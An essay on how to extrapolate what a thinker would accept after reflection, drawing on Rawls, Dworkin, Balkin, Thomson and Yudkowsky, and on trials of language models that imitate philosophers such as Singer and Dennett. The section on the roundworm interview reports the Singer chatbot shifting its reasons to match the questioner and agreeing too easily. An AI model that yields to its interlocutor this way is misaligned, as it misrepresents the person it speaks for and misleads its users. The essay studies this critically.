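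The remaining possibility, that two endpoints were open, seems to me to describe Rawls's position in 1979 best. In a 1999 afterword, Beitz called the rival views social liberalism and cosmopolitan liberalism and said that neither was easy to dismiss. Social liberalism fits widely held beliefs about national communities, while cosmopolitan liberalism treats domestic and global questions from a single point of view. In the formal model's terms, an extrapolator who starts from Rawls's 1971 sketch would find social liberalism more faithful and cosmopolitan liberalism more systematic, and nothing Rawls had published by 1979 clearly settled how to weigh faithfulness against systematicity. An extrapolator could have said then that Rawls would have to extend his principles or find a better reason to stop at the border, without saying which he would do.

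After 1999, an extrapolator can no longer treat the two endpoints as equally representative of Rawls's view. He can still argue that Rawls's reflection was incomplete, but he should then name an argument that would have changed Rawls's mind, and Rawls had already considered the obvious ones.

Beitz's view changed too. His afterword separates a weak thesis, that whatever distributive principles hold within countries should also hold between them, from a strong thesis, that the right principle is Rawls's. He now considered the weak thesis more basic. He also no longer thought that the amount of trade between countries explained in any specific way why justice should govern the world economy. Anyone who had attributed the whole 1979 argument to Rawls would have given him a premise that Beitz himself came to doubt.

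### Concepts and conceptions

The people who wrote the American Constitution can't answer their interpreters, as Rawls could. Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, proposed a way to interpret them in a 1972 essay in The New York Review of Books. President Nixon was then attacking the Supreme Court's decisions against school segregation, which began with *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. The Court had relied on the constitutional guarantee of "equal protection of the laws", which doesn't mention schools. Dworkin thought lawyers had assumed, largely without noticing, that such a clause forbids only what its framers considered a violation, or would have if they had thought of it. On this assumption, if the framers saw nothing wrong with separate schools, the judges in *Brown* were imposing their own ideas of justice.

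Dworkin replied with an example. A father tells his children not to treat others unfairly. He has some examples in mind, but he expects the children to apply the instruction to situations he never thought of. One of them could also convince him that something he considered fair was unfair. He would then say that his instruction had covered the case all along, not that he had changed it.

In Dworkin's terms, the father appealed to the concept of fairness rather than his own conception of it. People who share a concept agree on many standard cases and use them to test disputed ones. A conception is a particular theory of what makes the standard cases unfair. The father would have laid down a conception if he had listed his wishes about controversial cases or told the children to follow Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. Dworkin thought the Constitution's broad clauses appeal to concepts, so he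 concluded that a court deciding whether the death penalty is "cruel" shouldn't give much weight to the fact that it was a standard punishment when the clause was adopted.

The example depends on what this father would say if somebody corrected him. Another father might use the same words to tell his children to be fair, but take it for granted that the eldest chooses first. If the youngest objected, he would answer that he never meant to abolish that custom. Dworkin's evidence for reading the Constitution like the first father's instruction is that people who want to lay down a conception usually say so in specific language. This is reasonable evidence, but people also leave out whatever they assume nobody will question.

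Trolley principles differ in the same respect. A thinker can easily say that she misapplied her claim that negative duties outweigh positive ones, but it is much harder for her to say this about s4.

### What people expected a text to do

The later legal debate concerns originalism, the theory that judges should follow the Constitution's original meaning. *Justice Scalia's Originalism in Practice* (2025) describes, and then qualifies, the conventional account that Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia looked for what the words meant to a reasonable person when they were enacted. That meaning can differ from how people then expected courts to apply the words, which the constitutional scholar Jack Balkin calls the "original expected application". In *Abortion and Original Meaning* (2007), Balkin argues that the original meaning is binding law and the expected application is not, and complains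 that Scalia conflated the two in practice.

Balkin follows the original meaning of the text and the principles behind it, then decides how they apply today. This is close to Dworkin's view of the broad clauses, but Balkin presents it as fidelity to original meaning. In *Underlying Principles*, Barnett, an originalist, called it startling news that Balkin had become one too. *The Sacrifice of the New Originalism*, by Colby, traces a similar move among originalists from expected applications toward objective principles, so the distinction between applications and principles no longer neatly separates originalists from their critics.

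Suppose that most people who supported the equal protection clause in 1868 expected it to leave segregated schools alone. Whether they were mistaken depends on how we state the principle behind the clause:

| Principle | Segregated schools | Their expectation |
|---|---|---|
| States must not use law to keep one race below another | Forbidden, since they do this | Mistaken |
| States must provide every race with facilities of equal quality | Forbidden only if unequal | Depends on the schools |
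| States must give every race the same rights to make contracts, own property and use the courts | Permitted | Correct |

Being told to follow the principle isn't enough for us to know which row to choose. Balkin's critics object that he loses important information by disregarding expected applications. They are right that these expectations can be evidence of what people meant, and if we ignore them altogether, we can choose whichever principle gives the result we want. But if we rejected every principle that conflicted with them, we could never find that people were mistaken about how their own principle applies.

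The reasons behind an expectation help here. Someone who approved of separate schools because he thought they would be equally good held a factual belief that evidence about the schools could correct. But if he approved of them because he wanted to keep Black children in a lower position, his aim conflicts directly with the first principle, and it is harder to argue that he had accepted that principle and merely misapplied it.

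### How a constitution differs from a thinker's view

A constitution has many authors. Some supporters of a clause may have expected it to end a practice that others expected it to protect, and vague wording may have helped them agree. They may then have accepted the same text without sharing a view that we could extrapolate. A single thinker can also have inconsistent commitments, but she could try to reconcile them herself.

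The text also has legal authority that the expectations behind it lack, which is why Balkin doesn't treat expected applications as binding. That reason doesn't apply to a thinker like Thomson, because nobody enacted s4. Her judgment that the bystander may turn the trolley (s2) was as much a part of her view in 1985 as any principle she accepted, so an extrapolator can't set it aside as an expectation about how her principles would apply. For the same reason, if she says that she worded a principle badly, her correction counts, whereas a legislator can't amend a law by later explaining what he meant.

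Because a legal text binds people, courts have to decide cases even when the evidence doesn't settle its meaning. They may also have reasons to depart from the most faithful reading. Dworkin mentions respect for other institutions' decisions and the value of stable legal doctrine. Someone extrapolating a thinker's view has neither reason and can leave a question open.

Dworkin also says that a court can enforce a ban on cruelty only by deciding for itself what is cruel, just as the children have to decide for themselves what is fair. According to an essay in an American Philosophical Association newsletter, he assessed rival interpretations partly by how well they fit the law and partly by how acceptable they are. The essay then considers the challenge that people disagree about values. That challenge is more serious for an extrapolator, who has to ask which version of a principle the thinker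 would find acceptable, not which one the extrapolator prefers.

### Mistake or misstatement

The two disputes suggest a test: how would the author respond if we showed her that her principle conflicts with her application of it? We correct the application if she would call it a mistake, and rewrite the principle if she would say she had stated it badly. Dworkin's father would admit a mistake, while the father who favors the eldest would say he had spoken too broadly. Rawls's answer was closer to the second father's, although he would have said that it was his critics who had stated the principle too broadly.

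The best evidence about an author's answer is usually how she reached the judgment. If she derived it from the principle and a factual belief, she will probably call the judgment a mistake when that belief turns out to be false. If she would have rejected the principle had she known it contradicted the judgment, she is more likely to restate the principle. In 1979 the evidence about Rawls was mixed. He had assumed that societies were self-sufficient, which suggested that he might change his mind once he dropped the assumption. But he had also said that the principles for relations between states would bring "no surprises", which suggested that he wanted to keep the traditional rules.

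One objection is that we often can't run the test. We can ask a living author, as people can ask Singer about the chatbot that represents him, but most authors whose views we extrapolate are dead, and many left no record of why they made a particular judgment. We then have to imagine their answer, and we can easily imagine them agreeing with us. A reader who already believes in global redistribution may picture Rawls admitting a mistake, while one who values national independence may picture him explaining that the critics misunderstood him.

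Even when we can ask the author, his answer may depend on how we describe the case. Suppose we could question a legislator who voted for the equal protection clause and expected segregated schools to continue. If we describe a girl who walks past a good school every morning to reach a bad one, and ask whether the law protects her equally, he may admit that he was mistaken. If we tell him instead that judges will use his clause to order children bused across a county, he may say that he worded it too broadly. Both descriptions could be accurate, and he could sincerely give either answer. Giving him both descriptions together might settle the question, but he might also respond to whichever he heard last.

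An author may also change their first answer after further reflection. Rawls said that his principles didn't extend across borders, and Pogge replied that this conflicted with Rawls's own reasons for caring about just institutions at all. So the test has to include the author's response to such replies, which makes it much harder to run on somebody else's behalf. If we can't tell how the legislator would respond, we can still argue that the clause forbids segregated schools, but we can't claim that he would have agreed.

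## Language models that speak for a thinker

A language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a passage or answer a question. Some developers have adapted such models to answer as a particular philosopher, so people who can't question the philosopher can question the model instead. This would help an extrapolator if the model could predict what the philosopher would accept after reflection. Most trials so far have checked only whether the model's answers resemble what the philosopher has already said, which is an easier test.

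### How Ghose built Peter Singer AI

Sankalpa Ghose, of Alethic Research, showed Singer a first chatbot version of him at a Princeton conference in October 2023 and released a later version to the public in autumn 2024. *Sentience and Beyond* (Ghose, Häyry and Singer 2025) describes how it works. Singer supplied his writings, and colleagues added interview transcripts and other material. When somebody asks a question, the system searches this material for relevant passages and gives them to a general language model, which writes the reply. Ghose also wrote instructions about character and priority topics, and revised the system when Singer said he wouldn't say something or would say it differently.

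Some of these corrections concerned only style. In *Is that what I think like?*, Ghose recalls that Singer found the answers accurate but less direct than his own writing, and complained about "delves", a word he never uses. Ghose calls the result a portrait of Singer from a particular angle.

An answer from Peter Singer AI can therefore reflect Singer's writings, Ghose's instructions, or tendencies the general model already had. One of Ghose's instructions was to give "excellent, friendly and efficient replies at all times".

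### The roundworm interview

On 1 December 2024, the philosopher Matti Häyry interviewed the chatbot about research on *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long that meets some scientific criteria for sentience. According to Häyry's later summary in *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?*, the chatbot began with a utilitarian weighing in which the harm to worms was negligible and the possible benefits were huge, but gradually accepted precaution after he introduced it. Singer objected that his simulation had been too lenient, which seems to mean that it gave in too easily to the questioner.

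The published transcript shows a different order. Häyry already asked in the first question what we should do "in the name of precaution", and explicit utilitarian weighing appeared only in the third answer.

| What Häyry raised | Reason the chatbot gave | What it recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution | The precautionary principle | Ethical scrutiny, but not necessarily a halt |
| Researchers must prove their work safe | Agreed, but wanted a balance with scientific progress | Researchers should show that they cause no unnecessary harm |
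| Whether uncertain benefits justify possible harm | Utilitarian weighing | Research may go ahead if it promises enough and does little harm |
| Whether hope is a good enough reason to proceed | Utilitarian weighing, with precaution under uncertainty | Careful assessment, and caution where the possible harm is significant |

In comments published with the interview, Singer said the chatbot had got nothing badly wrong, but he was puzzled that it had brought up the precautionary principle. He thinks utilitarians should treat the principle as an application of utilitarianism to cases where a probable moderate gain comes with a slight risk of disaster, rather than as an independent principle. He also sees it as a reminder that people give too little weight to small probabilities.

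The two versions of the principle can lead to different conclusions. Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 100 chance of causing 50 units of suffering and an expected benefit of 10 units. The expected harm is half a unit, so a utilitarian approves the experiment. Someone who suspects that researchers underestimate small risks might multiply the probability by ten, but the expected harm would still be 5 units, less than the benefit. Häyry's version forbids the experiment until somebody proves it safe.

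Singer held utilitarianism fixed and kept precaution only as far as utilitarianism supports it. What the chatbot held fixed is less clear. In Häyry's summary, it started from utilitarianism and then made concessions. In the transcript, it accepted Häyry's burden of proof in one answer and weighed benefits against harms in the next, without saying how the two fit together. Only its mild recommendation of scrutiny without a general ban stayed much the same throughout.

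The chatbot's reasons changed with the questions. It cited precaution when Häyry asked about precaution, and weighed benefits when he asked about benefits. This suggests that the order of the questions affected the result, but a single conversation can't establish that, because Häyry asked them in only one order. The chatbot might also have agreed because it was instructed to be friendly, or because of the general model's tendencies.

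Researchers could easily test this by asking the first three questions in all six possible orders, starting a new conversation each time, and then repeating the exercise without the instruction to be friendly. Order affects human philosophers too, but nobody could test how Thomson would have judged the cases in 1985 if she had seen them in a different order. The experiment would measure how much order affects the chatbot, but Singer himself might be more or less susceptible.

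Singer also listed points on which he would have argued back. He would have said more clearly that an animal with a few hundred neurons probably can't feel pain. Häyry had assumed that we may not expose people to disgusting smells, and asked why we may do it to worms. Singer questioned this assumption, which the chatbot had not done. He thinks an ethics committee should allow such exposure if people can easily move away and the research is promising.

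Singer's last objection was to Häyry's negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering. Taken strictly, Singer said, it forbids inflicting one momentary pinprick even if doing so would greatly increase the happiness of billions, and "surely it isn't wrong" to inflict it. Singer used a judgment about a case to reject a principle, so a chatbot that strictly applied the method he defended in 2005 might never have made this argument.

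The interview comes closer to testing extrapolation than most trials do, because two of the ideas under discussion conflicted and Singer could say how he would reconcile them. But he had helped to develop the chatbot, and he gave his view after reading its answers. His approval shows that he found those answers acceptable, but it doesn't show that the chatbot would have predicted his own.

### Whether the work or the author has the last word

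Häyry asks what would follow if Singer's published work supported more precaution than Singer himself accepts. He questions whether Singer's current opinion should settle the matter. The natural reason to defer to Singer is that the chatbot only approximates his ideas, but Häyry points out that Singer is also interpreting his own earlier views, and asks why the latest interpretation should count as the authentic one. Developers could keep editing a chatbot to match its philosopher's current opinions, or they could let it describe what the whole body of work implies. In the second case, a philosopher who disagreed might be hindering his own philosophy.

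In *Am I standing in the way of my own philosophy?*, Singer (2025) says he has an advantage over Hegel, whose followers reinterpreted him after his death, because Singer is still alive. If his past writings suggest a different answer from the one he gives now, he can say he was mistaken and explain why. Other people may reject his reasons and prefer the chatbot's answer. He therefore thinks that the chatbot makes changes in his views easier to see, and that he can't stand in the way of his own philosophy.

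Häyry's question combines three others: what Singer's published work implies, what Singer thinks now, and what he would accept after reflection. Singer's answer settles what he thinks now, but not what his published work implies, since other people can read his books too. His answer is also strong evidence of what he would accept after reflection, especially when he gives reasons, as Rawls did when he replied to his interpreters. But he could still change his mind after hearing a better argument.

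The interview gives little reason to think that Singer's work favors more precaution. The chatbot endorsed precaution after Häyry suggested it, and it may have been agreeing with him instead of drawing on Singer's books. Anyone who thinks the books favor more precaution should be able to cite passages. Editing the chatbot to match Singer's latest opinions would also make it less useful as evidence. If Ghose corrected its answers about roundworms, its later agreement with Singer about roundworms would show only that the correction worked.

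### The Dennett experiment

In an earlier trial, the judges were not told which answers came from the machine. *Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser 2023) describes the trial, which used a model of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind. In 2022 the researchers further trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model several generations older than today's, on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles. They asked Dennett ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, free will and God, then put the same questions to the model and kept four answers to each. They discarded answers that were too short, and two others for different reasons, but never chose answers for their quality.

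Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work tried to pick his answer to each question from a set that also included four answers from the model. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The researchers had predicted that the experts would score at least 80 per cent, but they scored 51. Readers of a philosophy blog did almost as well, at 48 per cent, while ordinary participants scored 24 per cent, which was not clearly better than chance. The experts did best on two questions about fellow philosophers. Dennett called these philosophers "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model generally used surnames, and this superficial clue may have helped some of the experts.

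The most interesting result for an extrapolator came from asking whether we could build a robot with beliefs. Dennett replied that smart machines don't have beliefs because they aren't autonomous agents, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Only five experts identified this answer as his, while eleven chose a machine-generated answer that some existing robots probably have beliefs. Respondents later suggested that Dennett's reply seemed to conflict with his early work, which can be read as willing to attribute beliefs to machines quite freely.

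Dennett's short answer may have left out part of his view, so it may not show that the model extrapolated his early principles better than he did. He told Schwitzgebel and colleagues afterwards that he wished he had added a sentence, because he does regard chess computers as very limited agents to which we can attribute beliefs. The model's answers were also inconsistent. Another of the four was that building a robot with beliefs would be very difficult and that perhaps nobody was working on it. Someone who had asked the model only once could have attributed either position to Dennett.

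Schwitzgebel and colleagues warn that the model did not reliably represent Dennett's views. The experts gave one answer, that chimpanzees were very unlikely to be able to suffer, an average of 1.2 on a five-point scale of how much it sounded like Dennett. Current models would probably avoid many of these errors. But the experiment would still measure only resemblance, because the questions covered familiar themes from Dennett's work and he answered them without first working through a conflict.

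### Why matching a voice is not enough

Suppose somebody in 1990 had built two imitations of Thomson from her papers. Both write in her style and at first repeat her verdicts on the switch and footbridge cases. We then describe a bystander who could turn the trolley onto himself. The first imitation writes that he may turn it onto the workman instead. The second writes that he may not and, because of what this implies for the original case, withdraws s2, the judgment that the bystander may turn the trolley.

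Experts who compared the two with Thomson's published work would probably choose the first, because the second contradicts a verdict she had stated firmly. Yet the second anticipated her 2008 conclusion. A test of resemblance can therefore penalise a model for correctly predicting a change of mind.

Resemblance still matters, because an imitation that gets Thomson's recorded views wrong will extrapolate from the wrong views. But her papers contain thousands of sentences in her style and very few examples of her giving up a commitment, so a model can learn from them how she writes while learning almost nothing about which commitments she would give up.

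### Simulated philosophers who agree too much

When a thinker's record is thin, a language model may fill the gaps with views it associates with similar people. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt 2026) tests how well this works. Shi and Haupt collected the profiles of 277 professional philosophers and 5,281 answers they had given to a 100-question survey. They asked seven language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as each philosopher. The models received only career details, such as institution, doctorate, specialisations and interests, and none of the philosopher's writings.

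Shi and Haupt found that answers to a given question varied less among the simulated philosophers than among the real ones, whose variance was between 1.4 and 2.4 times higher.

The models also exaggerated how alike specialists are. In a larger survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favor an Aristotelian account of practical reason. The models' average gap was about 69 points. Four models also made philosophers of biology more likely to hold a biological view of personal identity, by about 43 points on average, although the larger survey found no significant effect. Shi and Haupt could not properly confirm such effects in their own sample because it included fewer than five specialists of each kind.

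Part of this uniformity comes from making the best guess about each person. If 60 per cent of the specialists in a field hold a view and we know nothing else about them, our best guess about each one is that she holds it. Those guesses will be right 60 per cent of the time, but together they describe a field in which everybody agrees. Shi and Haupt also used a setting that makes a model give its most probable answer, which encourages this uniformity. But always choosing the most probable answer can't explain a gap between specialists and others where the real groups don't differ.

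Shi and Haupt further trained one of the smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B, on 3,434 examples from an earlier survey, teaching it to prefer each philosopher's actual answer to the opposite one. This brought the overall pattern of correlations between questions closer to the human pattern and reduced a measure of the mismatch by 60 per cent. But the simulated philosophers also became even more alike. The variety of their answers fell by about 9 per cent, and they all gave the same answer to 15 questions.

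*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) reports a more favorable result for groups. Its simulated physicists and philosophers of science differed from the human groups by averages of only 8.4 and 8.9 per cent. But a model can match a group and still misdescribe its members. If 60 of 100 philosophers accept a claim, a program that assigns acceptance to 60 of them at random matches the group exactly, but is right about 52 individuals on average.

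For an extrapolator, getting the individual wrong is the more serious error. A model that predicts Thomson's views from what moral philosophers usually think will tend to keep s2 for her and miss her reversal. Giving the model her papers should help, but Shi and Haupt didn't test this.

### Whose standards of revision the model uses

A model with a complete and accurate record could still revise it in the wrong way. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, discusses the general problem in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He argues that AI systems will have to extend human concepts to unfamiliar cases, and that there may be no objectively correct way to do this. People may still want a system to extend concepts their way, because it is theirs. Since different people may reflect in different ways, he compares the question "whose version of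 philosophy?" to the question of whom an AI system should be aligned to. He doesn't try to settle either question.

The relevant standards for extrapolating a thinker's view are her own, as far as she had any. Carlsmith's distinction between capability and disposition explains how a model might fail to use them. The model might be able to describe accurately how Singer derives precaution from utilitarianism, yet still tend to balance precaution against utility as two separate considerations. Asking it about Singer's method would then not reveal how it will answer in his name.

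We could look for this by asking a model to resolve the same conflict on behalf of several thinkers who tend to revise their views in different ways. If it recommends a compromise for all of them, the standard is probably the model's own. The comparison has to include thinkers who would reject a compromise, because otherwise recommending one for everyone might be accurate.

### What a real test would need

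A brief search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that test predictions of a particular person's view after reflection. Joon Sung Park and colleagues came closer than most in 2024, when they simulated 1,052 people using interviews with each of them. Shi and Haupt report an accuracy of 85 per cent, which they describe as comparable to how consistently people repeat their own answers, though repeating an answer is different from revising it after reflection.

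Current models were very probably trained on Thomson's 2008 paper or discussions of it, so her change of mind, which would otherwise seem an ideal test, is an unreliable one. Telling a model to answer as Thomson would have in 1990 doesn't remove the influence of that later material. Researchers would need to use a model trained only on text from before she changed her mind, or test models on living people whose later answers nobody has yet published.

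The researchers could study teachers instead of famous philosophers. Suppose that in September, 200 teachers write down their views on late essays, including beliefs that conflict, like those of the teacher in the earlier example. A model reads each teacher's record and predicts which belief she will give up. The researchers hide the predictions from the teachers, whereas Singer read the answers before commenting. Over the following months, the teachers discuss cases and arguments, and in June they say what they now believe.

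The researchers should compare the model with simpler methods. If 160 of the 200 teachers give up whichever belief they held least firmly in September, a rule that always predicts that choice will be right 80 per cent of the time. A model that also scores 80 per cent may have learned nothing more, so its results for the other 40 teachers matter most. The researchers could also give the model one teacher's record under another's name and career details. If the prediction follows the career details instead of the record, the model is relying on a stereotype.

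The researchers should present the cases to both the model and the teachers in more than one order. They could ask the model the same questions many times, which nobody did in the roundworm interview, and see how often its prediction changes. They can't do this with a single teacher, because she will remember the first discussion, but they can give similar groups of teachers the cases in different orders and compare the groups' averages.

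The June answers also need checking. A teacher might stop accepting an excuse because she is tired of hearing it, and a model that predicted this would have forecast her behavior but not what she would accept after reflection. The researchers could let her rest, present the best case for the belief she gave up, and ask again. If she still rejects it and can explain why, her answer is a better standard for judging the model. Even then, a prediction that doesn't match her answer might describe a position she could have reached by reflecting just as carefully on the same cases in a different order.

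## What to report when the endpoints differ

An extrapolator who finds several defensible endpoints can report them in at least six ways. To compare these, consider again the thinker who was torn between paying people for their hours and paying them for their output. Her five initial judgments led to two endpoints, one built on the principle *Hours* and the other on *Output*. The formal model gives no reason to expect one more than the other, but suppose other evidence about her gives *Hours* a probability of 0.6 and *Output* 0.4. Somebody asks about j2, her judgment that if two potters make the same number of pots, the one who took longer should earn more.

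| Policy | Report on j2 |
|---|---|
| Give the best-supported endpoint | She would accept it |
| Give only what all endpoints share | No verdict |
| Give probabilities | 0.6 that she would accept it, 0.4 that she would reject it |
| Give conditional answers | She would accept it if she settles on *Hours* and reject it if she settles on *Output* |
| Ask the thinker | Whatever she answers, and nothing until then |
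| Leave the conflict standing | She accepts it, along with four other judgments that neither principle fully accounts for |

### One endpoint or several with probabilities

If the extrapolator reports only the *Hours* endpoint, he gives readers a complete position they can apply to new cases, but he hides the other endpoint. Readers who learn only that she would accept j2 can't tell whether the chance that she would reject it is 40 per cent or 1 per cent. The figure of 0.6 means only that she is more likely to end up at *Hours*, not that *Hours* is the more defensible position.

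The problem grows with the length of the report. If the writer settles five unrelated conflicts by choosing a single endpoint for each, and has a 0.6 chance of being right each time, the chance of getting all five right is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. Reporting a single endpoint is suitable when the thinker is dead and the record strongly favors that endpoint. It can also serve as a stopgap when the thinker is unavailable and somebody needs an answer. There is less excuse for guessing when the thinker is alive and willing to talk.

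Beisbart and colleagues ask whether their procedure should follow both branches of a tie instead of choosing one at random. Even an extrapolator who intends to report one endpoint should follow both branches, because otherwise he may not know that he has left out another endpoint.

If the extrapolator gives a probability for each endpoint, readers can see how likely he thinks the rival is. Blau (2011) gives intellectual historians similar advice in *Uncertainty and the history of ideas*. He thinks they should weigh competing explanations and report how certain they are, because they can never be certain that their empirical claims are right. Giving probabilities suits a dead thinker with a rich record, and it also suits a living one if the extrapolator wants to check his forecast against her answer. But a probability of 0.6 alone doesn't show whether he lacks evidence or her endpoint is indeterminate,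 so he should say which he thinks it is.

The extrapolator should also give probabilities for whole endpoints, not just for separate beliefs. The teacher in our earlier example excuses lateness for illness and family crises, but thinks a fair rule can have only one exception. She could give up the illness excuse, the crisis excuse or the limit on exceptions. If these three endpoints are equally likely, she keeps each belief in two of them, so each belief has a probability of two thirds. If the extrapolator reported every belief she would more likely than not keep, he would report all three, which is the inconsistent position she started with.

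### What every endpoint shares

A more cautious extrapolator reports only what both endpoints contain. For the pay example, he has to compare them on seven sentences:

| Sentence | *Hours* endpoint | *Output* endpoint | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hours* | Accepts | Rejects | No |
| *Output* | Rejects | Accepts | No |
| j1 (the watchman should earn more for a longer night) | Accepts | No view | No |
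| j2 (same pots, longer hours, more pay) | Accepts | Rejects | No |
| j3 (longer hours, more pots, more pay) | Accepts | Accepts | Yes |
| j4 (same hours, more pots, more pay) | Rejects | Accepts | No |
| j5 (the novelist should earn more for two books) | No view | Accepts | No |

She accepts only j3 at both endpoints, so the extrapolator attributes to her just one of her five original judgments. He leaves out j2 and j4 because she accepts each at one endpoint and rejects it at the other. His reason for leaving out j1 and j5 is weaker, since she accepts each at one endpoint and has no view at the other. If he also reported judgments that she accepts at one endpoint and doesn't reject at the other, he would keep j1, j3 and j5, but he would have to say that she might stop affirming j1 and j5. Judgments collected this way can also contradict one another because they come from different endpoints,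 though these three don't.

The size of the overlap also depends on the model's weights. With 0.45 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.20 for faithfulness, the same formulas again lead to two endpoints, but she now keeps both j1 and j5 at each, and the overlap contains three of her five judgments instead of one.

Philosophers use the same idea to deal with vague words. The meaning of "bald" doesn't settle exactly how much hair a bald man may have, so we could draw the line in many places. Supervaluationists consider every admissible line, leaving out absurd ones that would make a man with a full head of hair bald. A claim is true if it holds on every admissible line, and false if it fails on every one. Roberts (2013), in *Supervaluationism Without Gaps*, gives the example of Mark, who is borderline bald. On the usual account, "Mark is bald" is neither true nor false.

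To apply this to a thinker, we treat each defensible endpoint as an admissible way of settling her view. It is then true that she would accept j3, and neither true nor false that she would accept j2. This preserves some information that a list of shared sentences omits. For example, it is true that she would accept exactly one of *Hours* and *Output*, even though it isn't true of either that she would accept it. It is also true that she would not keep both j2 and j4, which is worth reporting because she started with both.

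The formal model already relies on a similar idea. Beisbart and colleagues count a sentence as following from a theory if every complete and consistent position that includes the theory also includes the sentence.

The main objection to supervaluation is that it can leave almost nothing to report. Adding endpoints can shrink the overlap but never enlarge it. A third endpoint at which the thinker gave up j3 would remove the last of her initial judgments from the overlap, even if that endpoint had a probability of one in a thousand. An extrapolator could ignore endpoints below some minimum probability, but he would have to defend the minimum he chose. A minimum also wouldn't help in the pay example, since nobody would ignore an endpoint with a probability of 0.4.

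The overlap may also be a position that the thinker would never hold. At the original weights, accepting only j3 would score about 0.967, whereas each endpoint scores about 0.992. She has a definite view about j2 at both endpoints, but readers may take the missing verdict to mean that she would be undecided. The extrapolator should therefore say that the overlap is the part of her view he can be sure of, and that she would accept more than that.

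This policy works best when the thinker is dead or unavailable, people want to rely on her authority, and a mistaken attribution would do harm. If she is alive, the extrapolator can use it to identify which questions he doesn't need to ask her.

### Conditional answers

The extrapolator can say more about j2 without choosing an endpoint by reporting that she would accept it if she settled on *Hours* and reject it if she settled on *Output*. He can assert both conditionals whichever endpoint turns out to be hers. They also show how her verdicts depend on her principles, which the overlap does not.

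However, he has to state the conditions fully. She might keep *Hours* but make an exception for potters, so he should specify in the first conditional that she keeps it without exceptions. Similarly, keeping s4 (one must let five die if saving them requires killing one) requires Thomson to give up s2 (the bystander may turn the trolley) only if she still regards turning the trolley as killing.

Conditional answers don't show how likely each condition is, and a reader who favors paying by the hour may quote only the conditional that suits him. Their number also grows quickly, since five independent conflicts with two outcomes each would give 32 combinations. They are useful for a dead thinker when readers disagree about which rule for resolving conflicts to apply to her, because each reader can see what follows from the rule he chooses. They also help someone who has to act for an unavailable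 thinker see which decision matters.

### Spread and muddle

A thinker can be hard to extrapolate because she might end up in several places or because her position contradicts itself. Yudkowsky (2004) names both problems in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, among other conditions. He first defines the terms for one person. A person's volition is roughly what she would want if she were better informed. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his volition is to have box B.

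Spread is the extent to which someone's extrapolated volition is unpredictable, whether because the outcome is indeterminate or because we can't work it out. For example, a 30 per cent chance that you'll want a banana tomorrow could come from quantum randomness, facts that nobody knows, or a calculation that is too difficult to carry out.

Muddle is the extent to which a thinker's volition contradicts itself. For example, you might not want a banana if you got one tomorrow, but complain that you had wanted one if you didn't. Fred would be muddled if he refused to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he was wrong, and was then indignant to find box A empty.

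The thinker in the pay example has spread because she might end up at either of two endpoints, but she has little muddle because each endpoint is consistent. Suppose we could predict with certainty that another thinker would go on asserting s2, s4 and the claim that turning the trolley is killing. She would have no spread, but she would have plenty of muddle because those three claims contradict each other. Learning more about her wouldn't remove the contradiction, since we already know what she thinks.

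More reflection can reduce spread, but it can also increase it. Yudkowsky says you might be unsure whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City, but would predictably move to Australia if you were a nicer person. If you are instead unsure what kind of person you want to be, extrapolating that wish may make hundreds of other decisions unpredictable too. He calls quantities such as spread and muddle "ad hoc" and gives no formula for them. We can express the spread in the pay example as 0.6 and 0.4, but muddle has no comparable scale.

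### Asking the thinker

When spread and muddle become too great, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down rather than guess. The natural person for an extrapolator to call is the thinker, because a programmer has no special authority over her views about pay.

If she is alive and willing, asking her preserves that authority more than any other policy. It would be better for the extrapolator to describe both endpoints, and what she would have to give up to accept each, than to ask about j2 directly. He may find that she rejects both, perhaps because she has thought of a principle that rewards hours and output together. He should also ask again with the endpoints in reverse order, in case the order influenced her.

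Her answer can hide the fact that she has only just made up her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case with vague words. If a speaker set a sharp boundary for the word "child", we would take him to be departing from ordinary usage for a special purpose, not reporting where the boundary had always been. We would judge his choice by whether it was simple, stayed close to existing usage and proved useful. Similarly, if she chooses *Output* when asked, we learn what she accepts now, but not that she was already committed to it.

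She may also answer without reflecting, or disagree with an argument that would persuade her if she thought about it longer. Yudkowsky says that in everyday life, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at extrapolating one another and too inclined to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. This is a strong reason not to act in Fred's name against his protest, but it doesn't show that he would still disagree after another year of thought. An extrapolator may therefore say that Fred probably wouldn't, as long as the extrapolator also reports the protest.

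We can't ask a dead thinker, but if a thinker is alive and unavailable, it may be possible to postpone the decision. Suppose she owns a pottery, falls ill before choosing between the principles, and leaves a manager in charge. He can record both the hours and the number of pots, pay everyone a provisional wage, and correct it when she returns. If he stopped recording hours, he would unintentionally rule out *Hours*.

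Yudkowsky likewise wants an AI to leave options open where humanity's choices are not yet predictable. He also thinks an uncertain extrapolation should count more against an action than for one. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He doesn't think this is a good reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but he thinks it probably is a good reason to stop them destroying existing cheesecakes. The manager could use the same reasoning to keep his records even if he thought she would probably choose *Output*.

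### Leaving the conflict standing

The extrapolator can also decline to repair the thinker's position. In the pay example, the drawback is smaller than it might seem, because the five judgments are consistent with one another. Leaving them alone preserves everything she began with, but gives readers no simple principle to apply to new jobs. Declining is harder to justify if she accepts s2, s4 and the premise that turning the trolley is killing, since she can't be right about all three.

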